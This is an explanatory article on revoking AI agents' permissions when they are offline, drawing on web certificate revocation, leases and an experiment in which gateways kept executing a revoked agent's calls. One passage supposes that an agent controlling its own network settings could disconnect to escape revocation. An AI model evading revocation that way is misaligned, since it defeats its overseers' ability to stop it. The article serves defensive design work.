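# Revoking an AI agent's permissions when it is cut off from central authority

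## What does revocation mean for an agent that cannot be reached?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, services or devices, such as querying a database, paying an invoice or starting a motor. It needs permission to do these things. Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. The people who gave the permission sometimes do this because an employee has left, a device has gone missing or the agent has begun to make mistakes.

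Revoking agents' permissions is an unsettled problem even on a working network. South argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, that revocation remains "largely unsolved" where agents pass permissions on to one another. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists issuing, updating and revoking agents' keys among its open questions. Revocation is harder when the agent, the service it uses or the device its model runs on has no connection to whoever granted the permission. Web browsers faced this difficulty before AI agents did, with the certificates that identify websites. When browsers could not check a certificate's status, they mostly let the connection go ahead, which engineers call soft-fail or failing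 open.

### The pumping station

A water company might run a maintenance agent, including its model, on a tablet that a technician carries to a remote pumping station. The agent is allowed only to read the station's sensors, open a valve and order spare parts from a supplier.

The authority is the party or server that grants, renews and withdraws permissions, in this example a server at the company's head office. It issues the agent a credential, which is data the agent presents to prove it may do something. Here it is a token, a short signed record that lists the three permissions and an end time. The verifier is the service or component that checks the credential and allows or refuses the action. The supplier's ordering system is the verifier for spare parts, and a small controller inside the station is the verifier for the valve.

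A policy sets the rules on when and how the agent may use its permissions. For example, it might allow the valve to open only while the reservoir is above a certain level. South describes a similar agent for a city's water network, with limits on reservoir level and pressure, and treats authorisation there as part of the case for the system's safety. The tablet and the controller each hold a copy of the policy. If head office tightens the rules but the station's copy isn't updated, the station runs on a stale policy, and a valid credential then permits something the company no longer wants.

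The timing of the check also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which settles whether a particular action is allowed. It places the authorisation decision at the moment of the tool call. A controller that checks when the agent asks to open the valve can take account of a change since the morning, which it would miss if it had only checked the tablet at the start of the shift and then left the session open.

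### Revocation, expiry, cancellation and deletion

People use several words for ending an agent's access, and the acts behind them differ in what they need in order to work.

A credential expires at the end time written into it. Nobody has to send anything, so expiry works on a tablet with no signal, provided the verifier's clock is right.

A token does not show whether it has been revoked. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) points out that a valid signature shows where a token came from and that its contents are unchanged, but not that the issuer still stands behind them. The token on the tablet stays the same when head office changes its mind, so only the verifier's information can change. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for revoking the tokens that many web services issue, describes two designs. In the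 first, the token refers to a record at the authority, which the verifier looks up each time. This makes revocation easy, but every action depends on the link. In the second, the token contains everything the verifier needs, so it works offline, which is why a pumping station would want it. For the same reason, a change at head office does not affect the token unless the company builds a further channel to the verifier or keeps the token's lifetime short.

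Cancelling a task requests that a piece of work stop, but leaves the agent's permission in place. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under *Tasks*, its extension for long-running work, a server must acknowledge a cancellation but need not stop. So the supplier's system may confirm the cancellation and ship the pump anyway, and the agent can order another one a minute later. Closing the app may not stop the work either. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the end of a process establishes only that one process ended, perhaps after it had handed work to a queue or a scheduled job.

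Deleting the agent's identity goes further than revocation. South reserves the word "de-provisioning" for the permanent removal of an identity and all its entitlements, because an agent that has lost only its current credentials may keep its registration and its standing with other systems. Commercial directories also offer a milder step. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* describes a setting that stops an agent from obtaining tokens but keeps its record, for example during an investigation. Deleting the template a company used to create its agents also removes those agents, and Microsoft allows 30 days to undo the deletion. All of these changes happen in the directory, but if the tablet picked up a self-contained eight-hour token this morning, it doesn't need the directory again until the evening.

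Revoking a credential also does not remove what the agent has learned, as *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) notes, and no other administrative act does either. An agent that has read the station's door code still knows it after its credential is revoked.

### Four ways to lose contact

"Offline" covers several situations, and they differ in who is left to refuse the action.

| Case | Agent's link to the authority | Service's link to the authority | At the pumping station |
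|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Only the agent has lost contact | Down | Up | The tablet reaches the supplier but not head office; the supplier reaches head office |
| (b) The service has lost contact | Up or down | Down | The tablet reaches the supplier, which cannot reach head office |
| (c) Agent and service have lost contact together | Down | Down | The station's outside line fails; the tablet and the valve controller still share a local network |
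| (d) The action is local, with no outside verifier | Down | No service involved | An old valve motor obeys any command on its cable; only software on the tablet checks permissions |

Revocation can work normally if only the tablet has lost contact. Head office marks the token as revoked, and the supplier looks it up and refuses the order. The agent does not have to cooperate or even be notified.

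Even a well-connected agent can go on spending after revocation if the supplier has lost contact with the central authority. The supplier must either accept the order without knowing the token's current status (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). It can at least track how old its information is. Under *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents on open networks, every check result should include the source of the status, when it was observed and its freshness.

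At common law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority but does not by itself end the appearance of authority on which an outsider may rely. A company that has presented the agent as authorised stays bound to a supplier who deals in good faith and without notice of the revocation. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but his earlier conduct still bound him to a trader who had no notice of the change. So the water company may well have to pay for the pump.

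When a storm takes down the station's line, the tablet and the valve controller can still reach each other but not head office. The controller can check the token's signature, its expiry time and the local copy of the policy, but all three checks can pass an hour after head office revoked the token. The controller is separate from the agent, though, and can keep enforcing whatever limits it held before the storm.

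The old valve motor has no such protection. Its only check is software on the same tablet as the agent, so anyone who controls the tablet also controls the check. The same is true for sensor readings already saved on the tablet.

All this assumes that the agent can still work out what to do next, which depends on where the model runs. If the tablet held only an app and the model ran in a data centre, the agent would stop working when the line failed, even though nobody had revoked its permissions. Its token would remain on the tablet, however, and if the token worked for any holder, the valve controller would accept it from a leftover script, a queued command or a person who had copied it. A cloud agent with its own connection to the supplier, on the other hand, could keep ordering parts while the tablet lay switched off in a van. Losing the network does not stop a model that runs on the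 tablet, which can go on planning and acting for as long as the battery lasts.

### Why no rule is always right

Suppose the station's line fails at noon, and at two o'clock the agent asks to open the valve. The permission may still be valid, or head office may have revoked it at one o'clock and been unable to deliver the message. The controller cannot distinguish these cases, because in both it has the same token and signature and has received nothing from head office since noon. Any fixed rule must therefore give the same answer in both. A rule that allows the request will sometimes allow a revoked action, and one that refuses it will sometimes refuse a valid one.

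Deciding at random does not help. A controller that allows the action with probability *p* is wrong with probability *p* if head office has revoked the permission, and with probability 1 − *p* if it has not. The two error rates add up to one for any *p*.

This problem closely resembles a well-known result in computer science. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, show that on an unreliable network no service that stores shared data can guarantee both that its answers are correct and that every request gets an answer. Their proof uses a similar argument: a server that has lost contact with another cannot distinguish two histories in which a client wrote different values, however long it waits, so it must either risk a wrong answer or never reply. They add that a sufficiently slow message has the same effect as a lost one, so the station could face this problem even without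 a storm. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, discuss agents' tool gateways, which check an agent's calls before passing them on. They write that no protocol without guaranteed delivery times can get new state to an unreachable gateway.

The two histories do not seem equally likely. At a remote station, outages are probably common and revocations rare, so most losses of contact don't involve a revocation, and a rule that allows the action will usually be right. Many everyday systems rely on this. Jacob and Hartenstein (2025), in *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief*, mention card payments on planes, withdrawals from offline cash machines and electronic door locks. With the locks, they suggest, a business may rather risk letting the wrong person in under a stale policy than shutting out the right people, who might include whoever came to repair the network.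 Our technician could easily be that person. But a bank can audit offline withdrawals later and pursue an overdraft, whereas water released through the valve can't be put back.

So designers can choose which mistake to risk, and they can choose differently for sensor readings and for valves. They can also limit how long the mistake lasts, for example with a lease, which is a permission that lapses at a set time unless the authority renews it. If an outage outlasts the lease, the agent will refuse even valid actions.

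### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke and the moment the permission stops working everywhere. The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues already allows for a delay in which some servers have received the revocation and others have not. The success response it prescribes is weak evidence that the permission has stopped working, since the authority returns the same response for an invalid token. Lane reports a stricter measure from Michał Piszczek, "Revocation Completion Time", which runs until someone has confirmed that the last path covered by the policy no longer works. That can be later than the end of the exposure window, because a station may stop accepting the token hours before anyone at head office can know it.

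Liu and colleagues break the interval into six stages: the authority records the revocation, it queues a message, it gets an acknowledgement, a receiver stores the message, every gateway starts to enforce the revocation, and the forbidden effects stop. Revocation can fail between storage and enforcement. In their main test, two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. With normal delivery, none of the 225 calls they replayed after revoking a session got through. When they blocked only the path between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still accepted the message, stored it and reported success, but its four gateways let through all 112 calls they received.

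The figure of 112 follows from how the experimenters divided up the calls, so it does not estimate how often such failures happen. The experiment does show that part of a network can fail to enforce a revocation at all, even when its delivery is confirmed. A second test used a live agent that chose its own steps. When delivery worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after revocation. With the selective fault, it made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases.

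Time alone doesn't fully measure the damage, because agents act quickly. Piszczek, as cited by Lane, calculates that an agent with a hundred accepted actions per second takes 90,000 actions before a fifteen-minute token expires. He would multiply the length of the window by the rate of action and the average irreversible impact. The impact is hard to quantify, but it can easily outweigh the other factors, because opening the valve once at the wrong moment could matter more than 90,000 sensor readings.

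Unlike a storm, a thief with the tablet can choose when to cut it off, and so can an employee who expects to lose access or, in principle, an agent that controls its own network settings. This makes it less safe to assume that most disconnections are innocent. It also means that every method of revocation depends partly on whether the party being restrained controls the channel that carries the revocation. If the supplier has its own line to head office, the tablet's holder does not control that channel, and switching the tablet to flight mode achieves nothing. If the station has no outside line and its controller gets updates only from the technician's tablet, the holder does control it. Signatures stop the holder from forging or altering a revocation, but not from failing to deliver it.

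## Why did certificate revocation fail on the web, and what repaired it?

Much like the valve controller at the pumping station, a web browser receives a credential from a party it doesn't know and must decide whether the issuer still vouches for it, sometimes while a thief controls the network.

A website's credential is a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA) issues it after checking that the applicant controls the name. When someone visits a bank's site, the bank's server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the CA's signature and the certificate's validity dates, which it can do without contacting anyone. A criminal who copies the private key can pose as the bank until the certificate expires, which in the early 2010s could take years. In April 2014, engineers learned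 that Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL software, might have exposed the private keys of millions of sites.

### From revocation lists to Must-Staple

The oldest remedy is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which the CA publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. Each certificate contains the address of the list that would cover it, and the browser downloads that list and looks for the serial number. Like the tablet's token, the certificate itself does not change when it is revoked. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an explainer from the internet address registry APNIC, notes that a CA could therefore make it valid again by deleting the entry, and warns CAs never to do this.

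Checking a single certificate can mean downloading a long revocation list. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 KB and that the largest list was 76 MB. The lists are also expensive to serve. According to *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025), one CA's bandwidth bill rose by an estimated $400,000 a month after Heartbleed.

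The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query. The browser sends the CA one certificate's serial number, and the CA returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange usually takes less than a kilobyte, but the browser has to wait for it before loading the page, and the CA learns who is visiting which site. The browser may also reuse an answer until its validity period ends, so even a check that works may rely on a status from before the revocation. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) measured a median validity period of four days for OCSP answers and seven for CRLs.

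Stapling removes the wait and the privacy problem. The site's server fetches the OCSP answer about its certificate and sends it to the browser with the certificate. The server can't alter the answer, because the CA has signed it. But an impostor with a stolen key can leave the answer out, and the browser then falls back on asking the CA.

Must-Staple closes that gap with a marker inside the certificate that tells the browser to refuse the connection unless a valid answer comes with the certificate. The impostor can't remove the marker without breaking the CA's signature. At worst, the impostor can keep using a "good" answer from before the revocation until it expires a few days later. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) describes this as an enforced hard-fail policy, meaning the browser fails closed. Must-Staple never caught on. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Let's Encrypt, a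 CA that had offered it for years, blamed a lack of browser support and web servers that handled stapling badly enough to risk taking their own sites down.

### The seat-belt argument

Without Must-Staple, a browser has to decide what to do when a revocation check gets no answer. Adam Langley, who worked on security for Google's Chrome browser, tested this for *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He sent browsers' traffic through a small program that let ordinary encrypted connections pass and returned an error to every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 showed no sign of the errors. Firefox 3.6 only removed the badge it normally showed for sites with extra identity checks. Chrome 12 displayed a warning that Langley expected many people to ignore, and it blocked only sites that had opted into a stricter security mode.

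Langley argued that this made the checks useless against the attack they were meant to stop, and in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) he compared them to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must get between the user and the site. The attacker is usually close to the user, for example running a fake Wi-Fi access point, working inside an internet provider or controlling a country's cables. From any of these places the attacker can also block the revocation check, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

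When the attacker is close to the site rather than the user, the user can still reach the CA. Langley accepted in 2011 that revocation would work in this case, but he had mostly changed his mind by the time he wrote *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). The attacker can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and staple it to the certificate, and that answer will probably stay valid until the attack is over. Anyone who controls a site's traffic can also pass a CA's ownership test and obtain new certificates. If the real owner gets one revoked, the attacker can get another from a different CA.

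Langley thought it unworkable for browsers to fail closed instead. Hotel Wi-Fi often has a login page that needs a certificate, but the network blocks the CA's servers until the guest logs in, so a strict browser could never open the page. CAs' servers also sometimes fail to answer for ordinary reasons, and each failure would look to the user like a broken website. If a large CA went down for six hours, much of the secure web would go down with it. Attackers would notice and flood the CAs' servers with traffic, and Langley wasn't sure CAs could afford to defend them.

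Liu, Tome and colleagues disagreed because they thought strict browsers would inform users better and put pressure on unreliable CAs. They were less worried about flooding, because CRLs and OCSP answers can be stored and served from many places. That is a fair reply on flooding, but it doesn't help a guest at a hotel login page, whose browser can't reach those servers until the guest logs in.

Another objection came up in 2017 on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers discuss common rules. Kirk Hall, who had earlier helped propose one of the alternatives to online checks, asked browser makers to turn the checks back on and keep failing open. He argued that even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, users would gain a great deal from seeing "revoked" in the other 90%. In *Certificate lifetimes*, Markham (2017) replied for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, by quoting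 the seat-belt line.

Hall's 90% is an average over all queries. During an interception the rate can fall to zero, because the attacker decides whether the answer arrives. So Markham's reply holds for interception, but not for every misuse of a certificate. If a CA revokes a fraudulent online shop's certificate, most customers' checks would get through, because the shop's owner doesn't control their networks. Hall was right about cases like this, though the owner could still staple an old answer for a few days.

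### What browsers did in 2015

Liu, Tome and colleagues studied site owners, CAs and browsers together. Using 74 scans of the public internet made between October 2013 and March 2015, they found 38.5 million distinct certificates, of which about 5.07 million had been valid at some point. From October 2014 they also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day.

By March 2015, CAs had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed. The share was already over 1% before the bug. Owners had usually replaced the revoked certificates, so under 1% of the certificates still in use on servers were revoked. The 8% figure is the better measure of the danger, because a thief can keep presenting a certificate after its owner has stopped using it. Another 4,384 certificates contained no address for a revocation list or an OCSP server, so nobody could revoke them.

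The researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 certificate configurations, which varied the revoked certificate's place in the chain of signatures and the kind of server failure. With default settings, no browser both made every check and refused certificates whose status it couldn't get. Internet Explorer came closest, and version 11 refused a site's own certificate if it couldn't get the status. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Two browsers on Android asked for a stapled answer but ignored it, even when the answer was "revoked".

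Stapling depended on site owners enabling it, and only about 3% of certificates were served exclusively by servers that supported it. The researchers describe a deadlock in which owners saw little reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little reason to check because owners rarely revoked.

By then Chrome had stopped most online checks and relied on a list called the CRLSet, which Google compiles from selected entries in CAs' revocation lists and sends to every copy of Chrome through its update system. Langley had explained in 2012 that a pushed list is harder to block. An attacker can defeat an online check by blocking it only during the attack, but must block updates continuously from the moment of revocation to keep a pushed list from arriving.

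However, only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revocations in the 2015 study ever appeared in the CRLSet. This was partly deliberate, because Google wanted to leave out routine revocations, such as when an owner replaced a certificate without suspecting theft. But even for the thousand most popular domains, where coverage mattered most, the list included only 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

The security firm GRC criticised this in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, accusing Chrome's developers of sacrificing security for speed. According to Langley's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), GRC also argued that a browser could download a CRL on a safe network and be protected later on a hostile one. Langley replied that browsers rarely had CRLs because they preferred OCSP, which covers one certificate at a time. He added that GRC's point was an argument for something like the CRLSet, though he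 didn't claim that the CRLSet was complete.

### A slow server at Apple

Langley made an exception for signed software, where a check that fails open is still worth having. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling any part of that person's network. If the computer checks the signer's certificate before running the program, the attacker would also have to intercept that check, which is much harder than sending an email.

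When a user opens an app, Apple's macOS may make such a check by asking Apple's OCSP server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. If the Mac has no connection, the app opens anyway. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, the server failed. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) reports that for several hours many people could not open the apps they used every day. Users found that their apps worked again if they disconnected from the internet.

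The developer Jacopo Jannone's *È vero che Apple traccia ogni app che apri?* explains that Apple's server was still up but extremely slow, so the Macs kept waiting instead of giving up on the check. Daring Fireball (2020) took a similar view, that Apple had planned for a missing network but not for a reachable server that did not respond. Software that fails open therefore needs a deadline, after which it stops waiting and proceeds as if the server were unreachable.

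*Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of statements and reactions from the time, includes Apple's explanation. Apple said that a faulty setting had kept Macs from storing OCSP answers and that a separate fault had affected the network of servers that distributes its content. The faults affected the two measures, stored answers and distributed servers, that Liu, Tome and colleagues had hoped would make strict checking bearable. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*, Apple promised an encrypted protocol, stronger protection against server failure and a way for users to opt out.

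Apple also seems to have made a quicker change. The developer Jeff Johnson noticed that Macs now kept each answer from the server for half a day instead of five minutes. This makes them less dependent on the server, but a Mac may keep accepting a revoked developer's software for half a day.

A few weeks before the slowdown, Apple had revoked an HP certificate by mistake, and HP's printer software stopped working on many Macs. The faster revocation takes effect, the less time anyone has to catch an error like this. After the slowdown, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson suggested that Apple send its list of banned developers to users' machines instead of having the machines query Apple.

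### A complete list in every browser

A complete list of revoked web certificates was hard to send out because of its size. In 2014 Langley found 4.2 million revocations in a quick search and calculated that they would take 39 MB in Chrome's format. He expected that to grow to about 300 MB within five years and wondered whether the bandwidth and storage would be better used for other protections.

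Three years later, Larisch and colleagues showed that a complete list could be far smaller. Their system, CRLite, packed 12.7 million revocations into 10 MB, with daily updates of about 580 kB. Schanck, at Mozilla, reduced the size further, and Mozilla turned the system on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 in 2025. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the browser now downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and a small update every 12 hours, an average of 300 kB a day. These downloads cover every revoked certificate recorded in the public logs Mozilla uses. Chrome's list is 600 kB and contains about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 out of four million. The growth that Langley feared has evidently not happened.

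The comparison with Chrome is slightly unfair, because Google chooses which revocations make up its 1%. Schanck reports that in 2024 Google added revocations that CAs had marked as due to a compromised key, which Chrome should then block within 24 to 48 hours. In October 2024 only about 0.3% of all revocations had this mark. Mozilla replies that the marks are unreliable. About half of all revocations come with no reason, and some owners probably prefer not to advertise a theft. This is a good argument for including every revocation, now that a complete list is small enough.

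### How the compressed list works

CRLite depends on knowing nearly every certificate in advance. CAs record the certificates they issue in public logs, under a scheme called Certificate Transparency. Mozilla reads these logs and downloads the CAs' revocation lists to learn which of the logged certificates are revoked.

The original version used Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. For each revoked certificate, the builder uses several fixed calculations to turn its identifying data into positions in the row, then sets the bits there to one. To look up a certificate, the browser repeats the calculations and checks those bits. If any is zero, the certificate is not in the filter. If all are one, it probably is, though other revoked certificates may together have set the same bits. The filter therefore never misses a revoked certificate, but it sometimes flags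 a valid one.

A browser that refused every flagged certificate would block some legitimate sites. Because the builder knows all the valid certificates, though, it can test each of them and find every false alarm beforehand. Suppose that there are 1,000 revoked certificates and 100,000 valid ones, and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of the valid ones. The builder puts these 1,000 false alarms into a second filter. That filter will wrongly match about ten of the revoked certificates, which go into a third, and so on until no errors remain. The browser works through the filters in order until it reaches one that does not contain the certificate. If that is the first, third or another odd-numbered filter, the certificate is valid, and if it is an even-numbered one, the certificate is revoked. (If every filter contains the certificate, the number of filters settles the matter.)

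Schanck uses only two levels. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla knew of 903 million unexpired certificates, of which 8.7 million were revoked. A first level that wrongly flagged one in 64 valid certificates would flag all the revoked ones and about 14 million valid ones. The second level stores enough information to separate these two groups exactly. Both levels use systems of linear equations, which waste less space than a simple row of marked bits.

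There is a limit to how far such data can shrink. If any *r* of *n* certificates might be revoked, with all choices equally likely, a list needs on average about *n* · *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For Mozilla's figures, *H* is about 0.078 bits per certificate, or about 8.8 MB in total. Schanck's list for that day took up only 7.0 MB. Some CAs revoke a far larger share of their certificates than others, so he got below the limit by encoding each issuer's certificates as a separate block. A block with no revocations takes up almost no space. His list uses roughly 6.4 bits per revocation, whereas Larisch and colleagues calculated 110 for Chrome's format.

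The method does worst when half of a block is revoked, because *H* is largest when each certificate's status is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Schanck considers an imaginary CA with 180 million certificates. It adds about 0.29 MB to the list when 0.1% of them are revoked, but would add 25.4 MB if it suddenly revoked half. In an emergency on that scale, the download would be largest when browsers most needed it quickly. Schanck thinks a CA would be more likely to revoke the certificates from one bad week, and grouping by expiry date as well as issuer would keep that increase much smaller.

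Coverage is not quite complete either. When Mozilla tested the system on users of Firefox's trial version, it handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% were for certificates that the list did not cover, and 2% came from users who had not downloaded any of the data. Schanck believes most of the uncovered certificates were very new, because a log may take a day to show an entry. He also notes that CAs are most likely to revoke a certificate shortly after issuing it, so the list is weakest when revocations are relatively common.

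### The end of OCSP and a fault in the lists

As lists improved, CAs and browser makers began to drop the online check. Let's Encrypt set 6 August 2025 as the date for turning off its OCSP servers, mainly for privacy, since a government could force a CA to record which sites people visit. The servers had also taken considerable resources to run. Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for ordinary certificates, for which a CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Another solution is to make certificates so short-lived that revocation hardly matters. Langley favoured this as early as 2011, and Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last six days.

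Revocation lists work only if the CA publishes them correctly. On 3 June 2026, Let's Encrypt learned from an internal alert that its published CRLs lacked some recent revocations. *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) attributes this to a fault in copying data between databases and reports that later lists included the missing entries. Until then, anyone relying on the faulty lists would have treated those revoked certificates as valid.

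Failing closed would not have helped, because the browser received the list on time with a valid signature. The signature proves that the CA published the list, but not that the list contains every revocation the CA meant to include. Checking that requires the CA's own record of revocations, which outsiders don't have. According to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, CAs usually stop publishing a certificate's status soon after the certificate expires, and there is no permanent public history that could be used to hold them to account.

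### What carries over to agents

The supplier in the pumping-station example could use the web's main remedy almost unchanged. Head office would send it a signed list of revoked tokens every few hours. If the supplier lost contact at noon, it could still refuse any token on the last list it had received. A company with a few hundred agents would not need Schanck's compression, because a plain list would be only a few kilobytes. The company would need to date each list so the supplier could see how old it was, and regularly compare the lists with head office's records to catch the kind of fault that Let's Encrypt had. If the supplier also made online checks, it would need to set a deadline for answers.

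The company can't assume that its agents get this protection. CRLite is part of Firefox, so an agent that calls services through an ordinary programming library doesn't use Firefox's list. Let's Encrypt warned people who use its certificates outside browsers, such as for private network connections, to check that their software still works when a certificate has no OCSP address.

Hall's defence of imperfect checks is stronger for agents than it was for browsers. Langley was considering an attacker who controls the network, but companies also revoke an agent's permissions because it has made mistakes or a project has ended. In those cases probably nobody is trying to block the check, so one that gets through nine times in ten would stop most of the unwanted actions. It would still do little against a thief who has the tablet and can cut its connection.

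The web is a less useful comparison when the station's outside line fails. A browser with no connection can't visit websites, and one that can reach a website can usually reach its update server too. The tablet and the valve controller, however, need only a link to each other. A revocation list that arrived before the storm still blocks the tokens on it, but head office can't add another token until the line is back. Macs are a closer comparison because people open apps on them offline, and Apple chose to let those apps run.

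A browser also checks someone else's credential to protect its own user from an impostor, so neither the browser nor the user has a reason to tamper with the list. With the old valve motor, the agent would be enforcing a limit on itself, and whoever held the tablet could delete the list or replace it with an older one. A better list would not solve this, so the station needs a separate component that can refuse the command, as the browser does on the web.

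With such a component in place, Must-Staple may be a more useful model than CRLite. It requires the party that wants access to bring recent proof that its credential is still good. The valve controller could demand a status message signed by head office within the past day, which the technician's tablet could carry. The controller would then need a reliable clock but no outside connection. A thief would gain nothing by holding back a revocation, because the valve stays shut without a fresh message. Let's Encrypt saw the drawback on the web, where a server that failed to fetch a fresh answer could take its own site offline. A technician who had found no signal since the day before would likewise be locked out.

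## How far do short-lived credentials solve the problem?

A daily status message for the valve controller would be a form of lease. Head office can revoke a lease by not renewing it, so no message has to get through. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea as a way to keep copies of files up to date across a network.

In their system, a workstation that fetches a file from a server also gets a lease on it, lasting ten seconds, for example. Until the lease ends, the workstation can reuse its copy without checking with the server, because the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If someone installs a new version and one workstation doesn't respond, the server waits for that workstation's lease to run out before making the change. For files that nearly every machine uses, the server broadcasts lease renewals at intervals. To change such a file, it leaves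 the file out of the next broadcast and waits for the leases to run out.

Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, which let workstations keep their copies indefinitely and relied on the server to notify them of changes. If a notice got lost, a workstation could go on using an old copy until the next check, which happened every ten minutes. A long-lived token with a revocation list has the same weakness.

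Short leases turned out to need little server traffic. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, each request to the server covers 1 + *Rt* reads on average. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease covers 9.6 reads and cuts the checking traffic to about a tenth. Renewal at the pumping station also adds very little load while the line is up. The problem is that the agent can't renew at all when the line is down.

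The guarantee relies on the workstations to end their own leases, so it does not cover machines that misbehave. That assumption does not carry over to agents, because a thief with the tablet would ignore the end time. The valve controller therefore has to enforce it.

### The longest possible exposure

Suppose the token's end time is *E*, and head office decides at time *R* to revoke it and refuses any further renewal. The controller accepts the token until its own clock shows *E*. If that clock runs at most *ε* behind head office's, then

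exposure window ≤ (*E* − *R*) + *ε*.

After head office revokes a permission, it can remain usable for at most the token's remaining lifetime plus the clock error. This delay is longest when head office revokes just after a renewal, because the whole lifetime remains. The limit holds even if a thief blocks every message, provided the controller checks the token's expiry time at each action and not only at the start of a session.

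The average time an agent keeps its access after revocation depends on when it renews its tokens. If it holds six-day tokens and replaces each one only when it expires, a revocation at a random moment leaves it with three more days of access on average. If it renews each token after three days as a precaution against outages, the average rises to four and a half days.

Suppose the tablet renewed its token at noon on Monday, just before a storm cut the line for 30 hours, until 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The table compares what happens if head office revoked the permission at 1 p.m. on Monday with what happens if it never did.

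| Lifetime | Token expires | Revoked at 1 pm Monday: exposure | Never revoked: time locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 pm Monday | None | 29 hours |
| One day | Noon Tuesday | 23 hours | 6 hours |
| Six days | Noon Sunday | 29 hours | None |

The exposure under the six-day token ends on Tuesday evening only because the line comes back and a revocation list arrives. If a thief kept the station cut off, the exposure would last 143 hours. If the controller's clock is five minutes slow, any token that is left to expire works for five extra minutes, so even the one-hour token would work until 1:05.

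### Shorter certificates on the web

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, available to every site. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) gave as one reason that revocation is unreliable, so a stolen key may otherwise stay useful for up to 90 days. More frequent renewal also requires a site to prove more often that it controls its name.

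Aas (2025), in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, planned to leave revocation addresses out of six-day certificates. According to Let's Encrypt's *Profiles*, updated in October 2026, these certificates still contain the address of a revocation list. Industry rules don't require one for certificates this short-lived, and Let's Encrypt may drop it. Let's Encrypt argues that without the address, software could not accidentally trust a revoked certificate. This is true only because nobody would be relying on revocation any more, and a thief could still use a stolen key for up to 160 hours. The trade-off still looks reasonable, because a "good" OCSP answer could also stay valid for days after a revocation.

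In July 2026, the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. McPherrin had no plan to make six-day certificates the default, because some site owners had not fully automated their renewals.

Certificate authorities (CAs) may currently issue certificates valid for up to 200 days. This limit falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers a 45-day option and will make 45 days its maximum by February 2028.

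A thief can use a stolen key for seven times as long with a 47-day certificate as with a six-day one, so browsers will still need revocation lists. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* mentions more efficient revocation as a benefit of shorter lifetimes, presumably because certificate authorities can drop certificates from their lists sooner.

### Credentials with no end date

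Many of the tokens that connect business software have had no end date. A program often presents an access token to the service and, when that expires, uses a refresh token to get another. According to an older edition of the developer guide from Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, by default refresh tokens are valid until revoked.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens of this kind to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens belonged to Drift, a website chatbot from Salesloft. Salesloft said that intruders got into its GitHub account between March and June, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August.

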